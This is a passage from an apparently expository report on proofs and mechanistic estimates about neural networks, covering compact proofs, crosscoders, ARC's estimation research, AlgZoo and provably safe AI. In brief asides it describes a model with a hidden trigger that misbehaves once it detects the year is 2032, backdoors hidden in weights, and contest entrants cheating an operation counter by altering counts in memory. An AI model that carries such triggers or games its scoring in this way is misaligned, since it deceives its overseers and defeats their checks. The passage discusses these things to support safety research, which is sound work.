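A program can bound the layer's error by comparing the rectangles with the area under the curve. The number of steps is proportional to the number of weights in the layer, and the program never runs the layer on all 59² pairs of inputs. Yip and colleagues obtained useful bounds this way and confirmed the explanation on another 150 transformers. Their result is the clearest example here of a missing concept preventing a shorter proof, since nobody could shorten this part until someone recognised that the layer approximates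 an integral.

Structureless noise limits this result as well. Gross told Filan that the bounds are "kind of bad", because the rectangles approximate the area much better than the proof can show. Some rectangles are too large and others too small, and nobody understands why their errors cancel so well.

### A first attempt at automation

In all these projects, people had to write a new proof by hand for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a procedure that could in principle automate this step. It uses a crosscoder, a second network trained to represent the activity in every layer of the original one. For each input, the crosscoder selects a few features from a large collection, and these should be enough to reconstruct that activity.

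The proof first calculates how well the original network would perform if the crosscoder's description were exact. It then bounds the error in the description one layer at a time:

εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + δₗ

Here εₗ bounds the error after layer l, Kₗ is the largest factor by which that layer can magnify an existing error, and δₗ bounds the new error that arises at that layer. The factors multiply, so if each of ten layers could double an error, an initial error could grow 1,024-fold.

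Part of the new error comes from interactions between features. To save computation, the proof passes the features through the network separately, which is exact only if their effects are additive. Suppose one feature contributes 3 to the input of a ReLU and another contributes −3. Passing them through separately gives ReLU(3) + ReLU(−3) = 3, but the true output is ReLU(3 − 3) = 0.

The team tested the procedure on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories. The bounds were uninformative for the whole model but informative within a single ReLU-style layer. The team then trained the crosscoder to concentrate each neuron's input on one feature, which reduces the interactions. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30 percent of a neuron's input on average. The new training raised this to 80 percent, while the error in reconstructing the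 activity grew by only 20 percent. So researchers can make an explanation easier to use in a proof without changing the network, though the team did not get a useful bound for the whole model this way.

Gross had described the project to Filan when it was four weeks old and correctly predicted that the overall bounds would be useless. He was also unsure whether the proof would take less computation than brute force, because the computation required grows with the square of the number of features. The theorem concerns the model's performance on a fixed set of texts, which one can measure by running the model. For now the procedure is useful mainly for locating the parts of a network that the crosscoder fails to explain.

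### Prospects for larger networks

Gross sees no fundamental obstacle to proofs about much larger networks if developers are willing to change the networks in the ways described in the first section. He thinks this would take a lot of work but might be worth it where the stakes are extremely high.

He does not expect useful compact proofs about currently deployed large models. The best he can imagine is a slightly shortened brute-force calculation. For example, if a model treats two capitalisations of the same word alike, a proof could combine the texts that differ only in that capitalisation. He expects most explanations more complicated than this to make the bound useless.

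The experiments support both parts of his view. On the hopeful side, the cubic proof needed only one simple insight to eliminate the exponential growth, and it still worked with 20 numbers. But researchers who understood the main procedure of a one-layer network almost completely could prove only about 70 percent accuracy when they tried proofs of less than cubic complexity. A large language model has many more layers, nonlinear operations throughout and no comparable explanation of how it works. Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether their approach can scale, since that depends on whether interpretability can.

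Changing the network seems more promising, though as with certified training, the altered model might perform worse than the original. None of these experiments measures any such loss in a large model.

### What a strong prover could add

The useful lemmas in these proofs came from interpretability. People plotted weights, decomposed matrices and noticed patterns, such as the nearly identical rows of the attention table. A prover given only the theorem and a list of weights would have few clues to such a lemma. An AI agent that could also run experiments on the network might find one, but it would then be doing interpretability as well as theorem proving.

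A mathematical prover could help more directly with the general part of these proofs, which shows that each program's bound is valid for any weights, as it could with the bounding rules in verifiers. Gross and his collaborators made these general arguments on paper, and he says a proof assistant could handle them. Gross also reports that the first project's methods worked unchanged for permutations and modular addition, so new ways to bound errors could be widely useful.

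Compact proofs could also provide a training target for automated interpretability. Gross says that when OpenAI used a GPT model to label the neurons of another GPT model, it was hard to know how far to trust the labels. A compact proof can be scored exactly, because Lean can check that the program's bound is always valid, and running the program on the weights shows how tight the bound is and how many operations the program takes. In the talk *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross argued that a system that finds explanations automatically would need this kind of formal check to be trustworthy.

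The reward might be hard to learn from at first. Most partial explanations of a large network would give a bound of 0, so the reward wouldn't show which was closest to being right. Wu and colleagues saw this pattern, with most bounds near 0 or 100 percent. The size of the error terms would be a more informative reward, since the error terms can shrink before the accuracy bound improves. The crosscoder project trains against a similar quantity.

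A high score wouldn't guarantee that people could understand the explanation. Gross argues that a sufficiently compact proof would at least show that a short explanation exists, which would then have to be translated into terms a person can follow. For large models, Gross suggests starting with properties that are weak proxies for safety, which a later section discusses.

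## Estimates in place of proofs for random networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, concluded from it that proof is the wrong goal for large networks. In its view, structureless noise weakens the bounds too much. ARC now tries to estimate what a network does by analysing its weights, and accepts that these estimates have no guarantee.

### ARC's case against proof

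ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must account for every way the parts of a network might interact, even if the interaction is unrelated to the behaviour in question. Each possible interaction adds an error term, which loosens the bound. Showing that the interactions are harmless usually means proving that they follow no pattern, which is hard.

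ARC gives the digits of π as an example. About a tenth of the digits calculated so far are 0, which is what one would expect if the digits were random. Mathematicians think this will continue, but nobody has proved it. A proof would have to rule out every pattern that could make zeros rarer further along. ARC thinks that many facts about large networks are of this kind. Two groups of neurons may hardly affect each other just because their weights happen not to align, which leaves no structure to base a proof on.

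In reply, Gross proposes training networks to have less noise, much as certified training gives image classifiers short robustness proofs. ARC's argument therefore applies mainly to networks trained for performance alone, which are the ones companies deploy, and doesn't show that proofs about large networks are impossible. Certified classifiers lose a lot of accuracy, and nobody knows how much performance a language model would lose from similar training. Some irregularity also comes from the task. For example, no training penalty could make a network's output regular if the network learned to compute a cryptographic hash function, whose outputs look random.

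### Presuming independence

ARC instead proposes assuming there is no structure until someone points some out, and making the best guess on that basis. For the digits of π, the guess is that one in ten is 0. For the earlier sum of 32,768 terms, each 1 or −1, the guess is 0, while the worst-case bound is 32,768.

Such a conclusion is defeasible, so new information can overturn it. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, imagines a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032, perhaps from several clues in its input, such as the president's name. Suppose the model checks three clues and misbehaves only if all three fit, and each fits on one input in 1,000. If we presume the clues are independent, we estimate that the model misbehaves on one input in a billion. If someone then notices that the same newspaper article supplies all three clues,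 the estimate could rise to one in 1,000. ARC hopes to reach reliable conclusions by searching thoroughly for such connections. Such a search is still weaker than a proof, which would have to cover the connections that nobody found.

ARC tried the approach on the small transformer that finds the largest of several numbers. The calculation roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates came much closer to the network's true accuracy than the bounds from the compact proofs did.

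ARC calls estimates like these mechanistic. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer of ARC admits that the term has no clear definition, but the basic rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. His example is estimating what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. (The number 10 = 2 × 5 has two, while 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three.) Suppose we check 1,000 random numbers and find that 530 have an even number of prime factors. Sampling gives an estimate of 53 percent. A mechanistic estimate treats each unchecked number as equally likely to have an even or odd count, so the 30 extra cases move it from 50 percent by less than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. The true share is very close to half, so the mechanistic estimate is far more accurate.

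The estimate would be far worse if the numbers had some structure that nobody had pointed out. Winer says the independence he assumes here is unproven but would follow from the Riemann Hypothesis.

### Surprise accounting

Some explanations that prove nothing are still better than others. ARC measured the difference in bits, using a method called surprise accounting. An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit. An explanation's total is the surprise of the coincidences it assumes plus the surprise that remains once one accepts the explanation, and a lower total is better.

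ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The top and bottom halves each combine the same inputs into one value, and a final OR gate joins the two. The gates look random, but the circuit returns TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

| What the explanation notes | Bits taken for granted | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
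| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates do too | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs has a 1/2 chance of being TRUE, so each TRUE carries 1 bit of surprise. Noting that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit and reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, because an OR gate with random inputs returns TRUE three times in four.

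The top and bottom halves have 15 matching pairs of wires. In the first layer, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. This pattern takes 15 bits to specify. It makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than they would by chance, which raises the probability of TRUE to 0.78125.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, which add 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half always returns the opposite of the top half. No surprise remains, because one of the two halves must return TRUE.

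Only the complete explanation is a proof. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates is most of the way to the full explanation but lowers the total by only 0.08 bits, so a program that searched for explanations by lowering the total would get almost no reward for this step. Accuracy bounds cause a similar problem when they stay at 0 until an explanation is nearly complete.

Hilton said in 2025 that ARC had made some progress with bits of surprise but had always found it confusing to justify that standard for explanations. ARC now judges an explanation by how well it helps estimate what a network does.

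### Two conjectures about whether explanations exist

The new standard comes from ARC's matching sampling principle. As Hilton states it, if random sampling can estimate a quantity, some mechanistic algorithm should be able to estimate it at least as well. For a network with weights θ, running about 1/ε² random inputs estimates the average output with a squared error of about ε². The conjecture is that a mechanistic algorithm can reach the same error in the same time if it also receives some advice about θ, which serves as the explanation. To prevent the advice from simply containing the answer, ARC requires the algorithm to handle questions picked at random after the advice is fixed.

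The estimator needs advice because structure can be hard to find. A backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, may be impossible to detect from the weights alone, but an estimator can take it into account once someone points it out. Hilton's argument for the conjecture is that sampling ignores structure, so an algorithm that uses the structure should be able to do at least as well. If the conjecture is true, one could, for example, estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

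The computational no-coincidence principle is more precise. It formalizes an idea of the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics must have a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states it for reversible circuits, which map different 3n-bit inputs to different 3n-bit outputs. A circuit C has the property P(C) if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

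For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, one in 1,024 of them would also end in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 cases. The chance of having none at all is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. ARC conjectures that a fast checking program V exists such that:

- for every circuit C with this property, some reasonably short advice string π makes V accept C;
- for 99 percent of random circuits, no such string exists.

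This is weaker than a claim about proofs because V may accept some circuits by mistake, as long as it rejects 99 percent of random ones. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, π would be a short proof of P(C). These circuits can encode logical puzzles, so short proofs for every circuit with the property would imply that NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

The principle doesn't require a reason for every coincidence. Hilton gives the example of a possibility that takes 10 bits to specify and has a 1 percent chance of being true. There are 1,024 such possibilities, so about ten should be true by chance.

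If these conjectures are right, a network's surprising behaviour has an explanation even when researchers cannot find it. If they are wrong, some networks may behave in consistent ways that have no short explanation. Neither conjecture implies that explanations are easy to find. The matching sampling principle is hard to prove or refute as long as "mechanistic" has no definition.

### Estimating the average output of a wide random network

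ARC has tested the matching sampling principle on several problems with random parameters. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that roughly match or beat sampling on problems such as counting the solutions of random logical puzzles, but still do worse than sampling on another counting problem, random permanents.

The most developed result is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the plain layered networks from the first section. Every layer has the same number of neurons, n, called the network's width. The weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a common choice at the start of training. The inputs are also drawn at random from a normal distribution. The task is to estimate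 one particular network's average output over all inputs, given its weights.

The algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates an approximate distribution of the signals at each layer in turn, without ever running the network. It describes each distribution by its cumulants, which are summary statistics of increasing order. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third order and above are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the signals depart from one.

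Weight matrices are easy to handle because the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means, and higher cumulants follow similar rules. ReLUs are harder, so the algorithm approximates each one by a polynomial that fits well where the neuron's input usually lies. It then uses a formula to calculate the cumulants after the ReLUs from those before them.

We can follow this by hand for the function ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)), where x₁ and x₂ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. Each inner ReLU has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, so their difference has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.682. If this difference were normally distributed, the average output would be 0.329. The true average is 0.282. The estimate is 17 percent too high because the difference is not normal; for example, it is exactly 0 a quarter of the time. If the outer ReLU instead received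 the sum of 128 independent differences like this one, the sum would be much closer to normal, and the error would fall to about 0.04 percent. In a wide network, every neuron adds up many signals, so the approximation works well.

Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, so doubling the width divides the error by 4 if K is 2 and by 8 if K is 3. To achieve this, Wu and colleagues had to separately treat cumulants that include the same neuron more than once, such as variances, because these don't shrink as the network gets wider. In a test without such adjustments, the error stopped falling with width.

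They proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm reaches a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², because it needs 1/ε² runs and each run multiplies by matrices with n² entries. Their algorithm is faster by a factor of n, up to a constant. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions rather than ReLUs, and it requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n². It bounds the average error over random weights, so it doesn't bound the error for any single network.

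Wu and colleagues experimented on ReLU networks of width 256 and obtained the true averages by running each network on about 17 billion inputs. For the same number of arithmetic operations, their best algorithms beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the algorithms did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise them for the hardware.

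The advantage grows for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step so that the network outputs 1 if a signal exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output a probability. Sampling N inputs gives little information about probabilities below 1/N. It usually finds no cases, and when it finds one, it greatly overestimates the probability, so always guessing zero gives a smaller squared error. With the computation needed for 5,695 samples, the algorithm had a relative error below 30 percent for probabilities around 1 in 570,000. It was more accurate than every other method they tried until the probability was close to 1 in 57 million.

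These estimates can also guide training because they are differentiable with respect to the weights. A dangerous event too rare to occur in the training examples could still affect the estimate, and training on the estimate would then make the event rarer. In a small demonstration, Wu and colleagues used this method to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

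### From random networks to trained ones

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Every network has random weights before training, so random networks are the base case. The inductive step would be a method that updates the advice after each step of training, so that the estimates remain good as the weights change.

This is much harder because training can create relationships that low-order cumulants miss. Suppose a network has five signals, each 1 or −1, where four are random and the fifth is their product. Any four of the five are independent, so no cumulant up to the fourth order shows a connection between different signals. The connection first appears in the fifth-order cumulant of all five. With 256 neurons, a full table of fifth-order cumulants has about a trillion entries, so the advice would have to identify the few that matter.

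One of ARC's ideas is to describe a more structured random process that could have produced the trained weights, then apply methods for random networks to that process. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated. Winer also argues that the advice has to come from watching the network train. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals no more than running it would. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless.

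Evidence on trained networks is so far unfavourable. Hilton described experiments with language models of one to four layers that estimated how often a model would give a particular unlikely word the highest score. The probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. The best method based on the models' internal signals did better than simple sampling but worse than importance sampling, which oversamples inputs likely to produce the word and corrects for the oversampling. Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem that requires it to identify and use structure. He adds that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag."

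Even a successful estimator would need someone to specify mathematically what counts as a catastrophe, and Winer thinks the most neglected part of ARC's plan is deciding what to aim for. Specifying the input set is less of an obstacle for an estimator than for a proof, because an estimator could learn from examples roughly what people ask a chatbot. Winer thinks this use of sampling is safe because nothing has shaped the data to look good to the network's developers, whereas training may have shaped the network that way.

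### What AI provers could contribute

Lean's kernel can check a proof about a network, but no such check exists for an estimate, which can be wrong without breaking any rule. An AI system that designed estimators would therefore need a different reward, such as a small error for a given amount of computation. Calculating that error requires the right answer, which billions of samples can supply for small networks and fairly common events. Nobody can directly check an estimate for an event too rare to sample, and ARC most wants estimates for those events. A developer would have to trust that an estimator that did well on checkable cases also does well on the others.

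ARC has already turned part of its research into a contest with this kind of reward, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which it runs with the company AIcrowd. Entrants estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks. According to AIcrowd, ARC's own methods break down as networks get deeper. The first phase with prizes raised the number of hidden layers from 8 to 32. One entrant went back to running the network on selected inputs. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026) describes the method, which relies on the fact that doubling the input of such a network doubles its output. The average over all inputs therefore equals a known constant times the average over a sphere.

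The contest also shows that such a reward is much easier to game than a kernel. In its announcement, ARC warns that entrants could cheat the program that counts arithmetic operations, for instance by changing the counts in memory. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* says earlier entries will be rescored if the rules for measuring computation change significantly.

ARC does not appear to have published any result obtained with an AI prover, but it encourages contestants to use language models as much as they like. One reason it gives for holding the contest is that some of its core problems now come down to improving a well-defined score, and it wants to benefit as language models get better at that.

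Provers could help more directly with theorems about the estimators. Wu and colleagues believe that their results extend from polynomials to general activation functions "with additional effort", which seems like work a prover could do. They also don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on narrow ones as the required error shrinks. These are ordinary mathematical questions that can be stated briefly.

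The no-coincidence conjecture is also short to state, but refuting it may be out of reach. If NP equals coNP, short proofs of P(C) always exist and can serve as the advice. The conjecture is then true as long as random circuits almost never have the property, so a refutation would have to show that NP and coNP differ. A proof of the conjecture would show that explanations exist for these circuits, but researchers would still have to find the explanation for any particular trained network.

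## AlgZoo: tiny trained networks without a full explanation

ARC turned to random networks partly because even very small trained ones had proved hard to analyse. In January 2026 it released AlgZoo, a collection of such trained networks, so that other researchers could try to analyse them. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks on sequences. According to the post introducing AlgZoo, the largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC also put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters but failed to understand it fully.

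ARC thinks interpretability researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous networks and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Language models can easily do AlgZoo's tasks, so ARC considers fully explaining AlgZoo's networks practically a prerequisite for fully explaining a language model.

### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has spent by far the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 0.5, 1.2, −0.3, 0.9, the answer is the fourth position.

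These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and store what they need in a few hidden neurons. The neurons start at 0, and each new number x changes their values from h to

ReLU(Wh + ux),

where W is a table of weights between the neurons and u is a list with one weight for each neuron. The same weights apply at every step. After the last number, another table of weights turns the neurons' values into a score for each position, and the network chooses the position with the highest score.

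ARC studied three of these networks closely. It measured their accuracy on numbers drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, and built a better network by hand for each one.

| Hidden neurons | Length of sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% |

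The inputs can be any real numbers, so nobody can run these networks on every input the way Gross and colleagues ran the transformer that finds the largest number.

### The 10-parameter network

With only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second-largest is the smaller one. In ARC's hand-built network, the two neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀) after the first number. After the second number, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, which equals x₁ − x₀, and the score for the second position is x₀ − x₁. The network's answer is therefore the first position exactly when x₀ is smaller.

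The trained network works nearly the same way. ARC rescaled its neurons, which doesn't affect its answers, and found that every weight has the same sign as in the hand-built version. Each neuron's weight on itself lies between −1 and 0, and its weight on the other neuron is at least 1.

These facts determine the general shape of the function. The pairs of numbers, plotted as points in the plane, fall into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the second position's score minus the first position's is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on the wedge. The network is right if this difference is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger.

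Four of the wedges lie entirely on one side of the line x₀ = x₁, and the network is always correct in those wedges. For example, in one of them x₁ > x₀ > 0 and a₁ > a₀, so the difference must be negative.

The line x₀ = x₁ runs through the other two wedges. The network would always be right there if a₀ and a₁ were equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore changes its answer along a line whose slope differs from 1 by about 1/2,048. Near a slope of 1, a line's angle changes half as fast as its slope, so the network is wrong in a sliver of about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two wedges. Together the slivers cover about 1/2,048 of a radian, out of 2π radians in a full circle. Pairs of independent normal numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the rate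 ARC measured.

The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. ARC could also have computed a₀ and a₁ exactly, which would have given the exact error rate, apart from rounding, so an estimate hardly differs from a proof for a network this small.

ARC also counted the explanation's bits of surprise. The signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, the comparisons of a₀ with a₁ in the four easy wedges for 4, and their near-equality in the other two for about 22, which makes about 40 in total. ARC calls an explanation full if its total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. It thinks this explanation plausibly meets that standard, since training probably had to make the two coefficients nearly equal.

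This method checks the wedges one by one, and the number of such regions can grow exponentially as the sequence gets longer.

### The 32-parameter network

With four neurons and three input numbers, the network applies ReLU 12 times, so it has at most 4,096 combinations of neurons being on or off. Most of these can never occur, but ARC would not consider a purely case-by-case explanation adequate. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases.

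The hand-built network for two numbers has an exact symmetry: changing the sign of both inputs swaps the values of its two neurons, and therefore its two scores. So we only need to check the pairs in which x₀ is larger. In a trained network the weights are only roughly symmetric, so a result for one case carries over to its mirror image with a small error. Relying on more symmetries saves computation but makes the estimate less accurate.

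ARC produced two estimates of the 32-parameter network's accuracy, which use different symmetries and take different amounts of computation. Both are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is about the smaller one. ARC used this analysis to build an improved version by hand, which makes a mistake on about 1 sequence in 10,000, compared with about 1 in 67 for the trained network.

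### The 432-parameter network

The largest of the three networks applies ReLU 160 times, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ (about 10⁴⁸) combinations of on and off states. ARC therefore looked for small groups of neurons with a recognisable function.

Neurons 2 and 4 form one such group, because they receive almost nothing from the other neurons. If their values are p and q, a new number x changes them to approximately

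p + q and ReLU(x − p − q).

The new values add up to the larger of p + q and x, so the sum of the two neurons is always the largest number so far, or 0 if every number has been negative. For the sequence 0.5, 1.2, −0.3, 0.9, the pair takes the values (0, 0.5), (0.5, 0.7), (1.2, 0) and (1.2, 0), and the sums are 0.5, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.2.

Three more neurons use this running maximum. Neuron 7 computes approximately ReLU(p + q − x), which is how far the new number falls below the largest earlier one. Neuron 6 computes approximately ReLU(p − x), which is the same comparison with the previous number left out, because p is the maximum from one step earlier. Neuron 1 combines the other four neurons to leave out the number before the previous one instead.

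Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the second-largest number becomes the maximum. In the example, leaving out 1.2 lowers the maximum to 0.9. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that computes the maximum with each of the ten positions left out in turn. It is 99 percent accurate but needs 22 neurons.

The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it can't work in exactly this way. ARC hasn't matched most of these neurons to neurons in the hand-built network. Most of the 11 neurons outside the circuit have dense connections, which makes them hard to separate into groups.

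The description of the five neurons is also only approximate. If neuron 2 received 0.98(p + q) instead of p + q, for example, the stored maximum would shrink by 2 percent at each step and by 17 percent over nine steps. The largest number could then look smaller than the second-largest. ARC has not worked out how the network's real approximation errors combine, and these errors become more significant for the more complicated neurons.

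A current AI prover could easily show in Lean that the idealised version of neurons 2 and 4 computes a running maximum, since the proof is a short induction. But a theorem about the trained network's accuracy would also have to bound the approximation errors and account for the other 11 neurons. Error terms caused similar problems in the compact proofs.

### ARC's challenge and its status

ARC has challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy at least as well as sampling with the same computation. Since the accuracy is known to be 95.3 percent, a method could get it right by luck. ARC therefore suggests testing each method on many copies of the network with random noise added to their weights. A better but more demanding test would use networks trained from different random seeds, and AlgZoo includes five of these.

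ARC says it would consider meeting this standard a major research breakthrough, although the standard may seem easy. Running the network once takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a sample of 1,000 runs takes about 3 million. Such a sample typically gives an error of 0.7 percentage points, and a mechanistic method would have to do equally well with the same number of multiplications.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a method that meets the challenge. The main public attempts are partial explanations that two readers posted in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One reader found a formula that uses the largest and second-largest numbers so far, and how long ago the largest appeared, to predict the signals from four of the neurons with an R² of 0.992. The reader only partly understood how the weights produce this behaviour, but thought that working it out was entirely feasible with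 more time.

The other reader, Martin Keane, found that disabling almost any neuron greatly reduces accuracy, so the five neurons that ARC explained cannot do the task alone. Setting every input except the two largest to zero raised accuracy to 100 percent. For these simplified inputs, Keane described the neurons' values as moving along a spiral over time and the output weights as translating the angle into a position. A smaller correction depends on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest.

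ARC replied that Keane seemed to be getting close, but would need to deduce such patterns from the weights instead of observing them in runs. Keane then found that the set of active neurons stays fairly stable after a large number arrives. Once we know which neurons are active, the remaining steps are linear, and a single matrix can replace them. There are only 90 ways to place two numbers among ten positions, so this could greatly reduce the number of cases. But the analysis covers sequences in which the other eight numbers are zero, and Keane did not report an estimate of the accuracy on ordinary sequences.

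In the August 31 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described such networks as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret" and matching sampling as surprisingly difficult.

### Too few attempts or missing ideas

This network is small and its task takes one line to state, so neither its size nor the specification can explain the failure. Perhaps too few people have tried, or they lack a necessary idea. The network may also have no short explanation.

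Few people seem to have tried to explain these networks fully. ARC credits six researchers and collaborators with the work behind AlgZoo, and only two readers posted detailed attempts. ARC announced no prize for this challenge, while its contest on random networks offers at least $100,000. The two readers made real progress, which suggests that more work would produce a better description of the neurons.

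A better description might not be enough, however. ARC understood five neurons but could not use that knowledge to estimate the accuracy well, and Keane had the same difficulty with a broader description. ARC expects that a solution will have to combine the analysis of neuron groups with the symmetry method from the 32-parameter network, and that a program will have to do most of this work, but nobody has worked out how. In the overview of ARC's research from the previous section, Winer says that ARC doesn't have a good way to encode the structure of a trained network, and that its best guess is that this will involve some form of compression. So even someone who understood every neuron might not know what form the explanation should take.

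The failure is only weak evidence that no short explanation exists. At 32 bits per weight, the network's weights take up about 14,000 bits, and ARC's standard for full understanding could allow an explanation nearly that long. Wu and colleagues' version of the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can match sampling assumes that the estimator is also given a record of how training or another process selected the weights. Working from the finished weights alone is harder. But a network this small is easy to retrain, so researchers could record the training and use that record.

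Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, says in *Returning to ARC* that good explanations very likely exist for all computational phenomena, but he gives less than even odds that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. His optimism comes partly from mathematics, where people have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. In his talk *Explaining computational phenomena*, Christiano (2026) used this history to argue that it might be possible to find explanations efficiently.

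AlgZoo looks like a counterexample so far, since training found the 432 weights automatically and people have not fully explained them. Christiano hopes that gradient descent will find explanations too, once researchers know how to set up the search. Slow progress by hand doesn't refute this, but researchers don't yet know how to set up that search.

The contest on random networks gives some indication of what more labour can achieve. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reviewed the entrants' write-ups and found that mechanistic methods could not compete with well-designed sampling on networks with 32 hidden layers. Entrants put most of their work into choosing better inputs and running the networks with less compute. One group, Team Puffi, had the new idea of using algebra from cosmology, which reduced the error of ARC's third-order mechanistic method by 77 percent, but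 the error was still nearly eight times that of the best sampling design in the comparison. Random networks lack the structure that training creates, so the result may not carry over to AlgZoo.

### Could AI agents supply the ideas?

No attempt by AI agents to solve the AlgZoo challenge appears to have been published. The challenge would suit them in some ways, because the networks are tiny, each experiment takes little computing, and a program can calculate the error without a human judge. But an agent rewarded only for a low error might find a better way to sample, as many entrants in the other contest did, and a person would still have to decide whether its method counts as mechanistic.

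ARC expects language models to take over more of its technical work and is hiring someone to lead this effort. But Christiano warns that conceptual research by AI systems may remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on a narrower kind of research. Their agents proposed training methods and data to reduce ten known failures of language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), without reducing the models' general ability. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method for reducing deception outperformed the researchers' ideas.

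The agents therefore contributed useful ideas, but public benchmarks already measured these failures, so the agents could try a method, check the score and try again. A training method can also succeed without anyone knowing why it works. Attempts at the AlgZoo challenge can be scored in a similar way, but a solution must deduce the network's accuracy from its weights, and agents that are good at improving training may not be good at that.

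If agents did succeed, researchers could test the same method on the networks trained from other seeds. If it worked without a new analysis of each network, that would be better evidence that the agents had found a missing concept. A long analysis that worked only for the original 432 weights would suggest that the problem had mainly needed more labour.

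## The proposal to prove a general-purpose AI safe

Some researchers hope to prove that AI systems far more capable than AlgZoo's 432-parameter network are safe, although nobody has fully explained that network. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that mathematical proof is the only sure way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a wider family of approaches they call guaranteed safe AI, which includes proven limits on the probability of harm.

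### The optimistic argument

The argument has four premises: AI provers will surpass people, checking a proof will continue to require little computation, people can specify what safety means, and engineers can design systems for which a proof exists.

The first premise has held up well. In 2023 the best result Tegmark and Omohundro could cite was a system from Meta that proved 82.6 percent of theorems in the proof language Metamath. They expected much more from provers that split a proof into parts. If the number of candidate proofs doubles with each added symbol, there are about a trillion candidates for a 40-symbol proof, but only about 2 million in total for two 20-symbol proofs. But the prover has to find an intermediate claim at which to split the proof, and people have found few such claims about trained networks.

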